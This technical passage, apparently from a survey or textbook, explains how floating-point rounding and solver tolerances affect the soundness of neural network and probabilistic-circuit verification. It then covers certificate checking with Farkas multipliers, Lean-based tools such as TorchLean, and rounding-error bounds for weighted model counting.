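Mixed-integer solvers also calculate in floating point, and they accept small violations of the constraints. By default, Gurobi lets a solution break a linear constraint by up to 0.000001 and treats a value within 0.00001 of a whole number as whole. In the ReLU encoding, the constraint h ≤ u · a, where u is an upper limit on a neuron's output h, should force h to zero when the binary variable a is 0. If u is 100,000 and the solver accepts a = 0.00001 as zero, h can be as large as 1. Tight limits therefore make the encoding more accurate as well as faster to solve.

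Some numerical errors add solutions that the network cannot produce. These can create a false counterexample, which the user can detect by running the network on it. Errors in the other direction are more dangerous because the solver may discard the only branch that contains a violation. This can happen if rounding makes the upper bound on a branch slightly too low or makes a feasible branch look infeasible. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) presents concrete cases in which two verifiers were unsound. Numerical errors may also explain some of the contradictory answers that Hojny and colleagues got from SCIP and Gurobi.

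Gurobi normally stops when its best solution is within 0.01% of its bound on the optimum. If it reports a maximum probability of 0.49998, the true maximum could be as high as 0.50003. A user who needs the probability to stay below 0.5 should therefore check the solver's upper bound, not its best solution.

### Certificates for linear programs

A fast verifier is usually too large and complex for anyone to prove its code correct. Instead, it can output a certificate, a record of the steps behind its result that a much smaller program checks. Users then have to trust only the checker.

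A Farkas certificate shows that a linear program has no solution. It consists of one non-negative multiplier per constraint. As Gokavarapu describes, the checker multiplies each constraint by its multiplier and adds the results. If all the variables cancel and the right-hand side is negative, the constraints contradict each other.

Take the clipping network from earlier in the branch where x lies between 0 and 1, so that y = x. To prove that y cannot reach 1.1, the verifier must show that no solution satisfies

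y − x ≤ 0

x ≤ 1

−y ≤ −1.1

With all three multipliers equal to 1, the inequalities sum to 0 ≤ −0.1, which is impossible. This check does not depend on how the solver found the multipliers.

*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) does these checks in exact fractions. It also proves that a problem with d variables needs at most d + 1 non-zero multipliers, which keeps certificates small. Solvers usually output rounded multipliers, so the variables may not cancel exactly. If the first multiplier above were 0.9999999, small multiples of x and y would remain. Given the known limits on x and y, these leftovers would be far too small to make up the difference of 0.1.

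*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) extends the idea to a verifier that splits the problem into cases. The certificate is a copy of the search tree, with multipliers at every leaf. If numerical errors have invalidated the proof of a leaf, the check fails there and warns the user. Another solver can then supply a new proof for that leaf.

The checker needs the same care as the verifier. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that the checker built into the verifier Marabou is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues rewrote the checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in prover. They also proved the mathematical results that the checker relies on, including those that justify its use of Farkas certificates.

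### TorchLean

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs with a small trusted core called the kernel. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TORCHLEAN*, present a system that defines neural networks in Lean as graphs of operations. It computes some bounds itself and imports others:

| Computation | Where it runs | What supports the result |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | inside Lean | a proof that every interval contains the true value, for supported operations |
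| Basic CROWN bounds | inside Lean | proofs for some operations, with looser bounds for others |
| Optimised α,β-CROWN bounds | outside | Lean recomputes each step from the supplied slopes and compares the results |
| Running the network on a GPU | outside | an assumption that the hardware matches the definition in Lean |

Lean doesn't need to trust the external optimiser, because it checks that each slope is valid and repeats the calculation.

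George and colleagues tested the system on 30 properties of digit classifiers. Inside Lean, IBP proved none of them and CROWN proved six. An external α-CROWN program found bounds that would prove 13, but these count as verified only after Lean has replayed them. Importing optimised slopes into Lean's own CROWN calculation cut the time from 22.6 to 14.2 seconds but proved no more properties. George and colleagues suggest that further progress needs better intermediate bounds or splitting.

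These checks ran in ordinary double precision. Lean's kernel can't verify results from the built-in floating-point operations, so the benchmark results still depend on unproved arithmetic. TorchLean also has an exact model of float32, which specifies every bit of the result, but it is slow. One stage of a search for a neural controller took about 1,212 seconds with this model and about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch. No one has proved that any particular graphics processor follows the model, either.

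### Checking one pass and checking a tree

A checker can verify an interval pass by repeating it and comparing the final bound with the threshold. A branch-and-bound proof requires much more:

| What the checker examines | One interval pass | Branch-and-bound tree |
|---|---|---|
| The question | the network, inputs and threshold are the right ones | the same |
| Bounds | one interval per quantity | a set of bounds or multipliers for every leaf |
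| Coverage | nothing, since there is only one case | the leaves together include every allowed input |
| Conclusion | the final bound meets the threshold | the bound meets the threshold in every leaf |
| Time | about one pass | proportional to the number of leaves |

For the plant's alarm, where one split was enough, a checker has to recompute both lower bounds and confirm that the two pieces cover the whole interval from 0.3 to 0.5, because the bounds prove nothing about any part left out.

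Large searches produce large certificates because each leaf needs its own. The biggest search in de Campos and Cozman's tests had 333,809 nodes, about 167,000 of which would be leaves if every split created two branches. Results shared between branches can shorten such proofs. In an example from *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), the verifier proves a tighter bound on a neuron before any split, so every branch can use it.

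TorchLean's format for branch-and-bound certificates divides the input region into pieces. It accepts a claim about a neuron's sign only if that neuron's interval already proves it, so checking the signs that β-CROWN assumes in each branch would need another rule. George and colleagues are still working on a full version of the optimiser and its search in Lean.

### Remedies for graphical models

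Rounding is easier to control in a probability calculation than in a neural network, because probabilities are never negative and adding them causes no cancellation. In *Numerical Considerations in Weighted Model Counting*, Bryant (2025) proves a bound on the rounding error for circuits in which every sum splits on the value of one variable. Let ε be the largest relative error from a single rounding. The error of a product is at most the sum of its two inputs' errors plus 2ε, and the error of a sum is at most the larger of its inputs' errors plus ε. Since the two parts of a product have no variables in common, the total relative error for n variables is at most (4n − 2)ε, however many operations the circuit contains. With ten million variables in double precision, this is about 4 × 10⁻⁹. A verifier could widen its computed probability by this relative error to get a sound bound.

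The theorem assumes that no number is too large or too small for the format. In Bryant's tests with non-negative weights, 628 of 1,000 double-precision calculations broke this assumption, 419 by overflowing to infinity and 209 by falling to zero. An upper bound that falls to zero would wrongly imply that a possible event is impossible. Bryant fixed this by storing a separate 64-bit exponent with each number, which took 7% longer. Calculations with exact fractions took about 90 times as long as those with this extended format, and 50 of them ran out of memory.

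The robustness check for a single prediction subtracts one joint probability from another, which can reintroduce cancellation because the two may be nearly equal. The theorem doesn't cover a computed difference, but a verifier can bound the two probabilities separately and then compare the bounds. For circuits that mix positive and negative weights, Bryant uses outward-rounded intervals, increases the precision if the intervals are too wide, and switches to exact fractions if necessary.

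*ProbLP* (2021) gives error bounds for marginal and conditional probabilities computed with arithmetic circuits compiled from Bayesian networks. It uses these bounds to choose a number format that is accurate enough while saving energy.

*Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting* (2025) introduces CPOG, a certificate format for the compilation step. A CPOG certificate contains a circuit and a proof that it is equivalent to the original logical formula. A checker verifies the proof and confirms that the circuit's sums and products have the structure needed to count every case exactly once. The checker and the program that computes weighted or unweighted counts both have versions proved correct in Lean.

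In *count-catcher*, Fichte and Szeider (2026) found that CPOG's unverified checker reported a wrong count for 7 of 91 certificates. CPOG's verified checker relied on two unproved lemmas, and Fichte and Szeider removed that dependency. Their own tool turns certificates for unweighted counts into Lean theorems. It succeeded on 96 of 180 formulas from a 2022 competition, with certificates of up to 33.9 gigabytes.

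These certificates apply to a fixed formula with fixed weights, not to a credal network. To certify an interval bound on a compiled credal network, a checker would also have to confirm that the formula represents the network correctly and repeat the interval pass with exact fractions or outward rounding. For a branch-and-bound search over corners, the checker would have to check a bound for every discarded subproblem. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) notes that the newer neural network solvers that give probabilistic guarantees also lack proof certificates.
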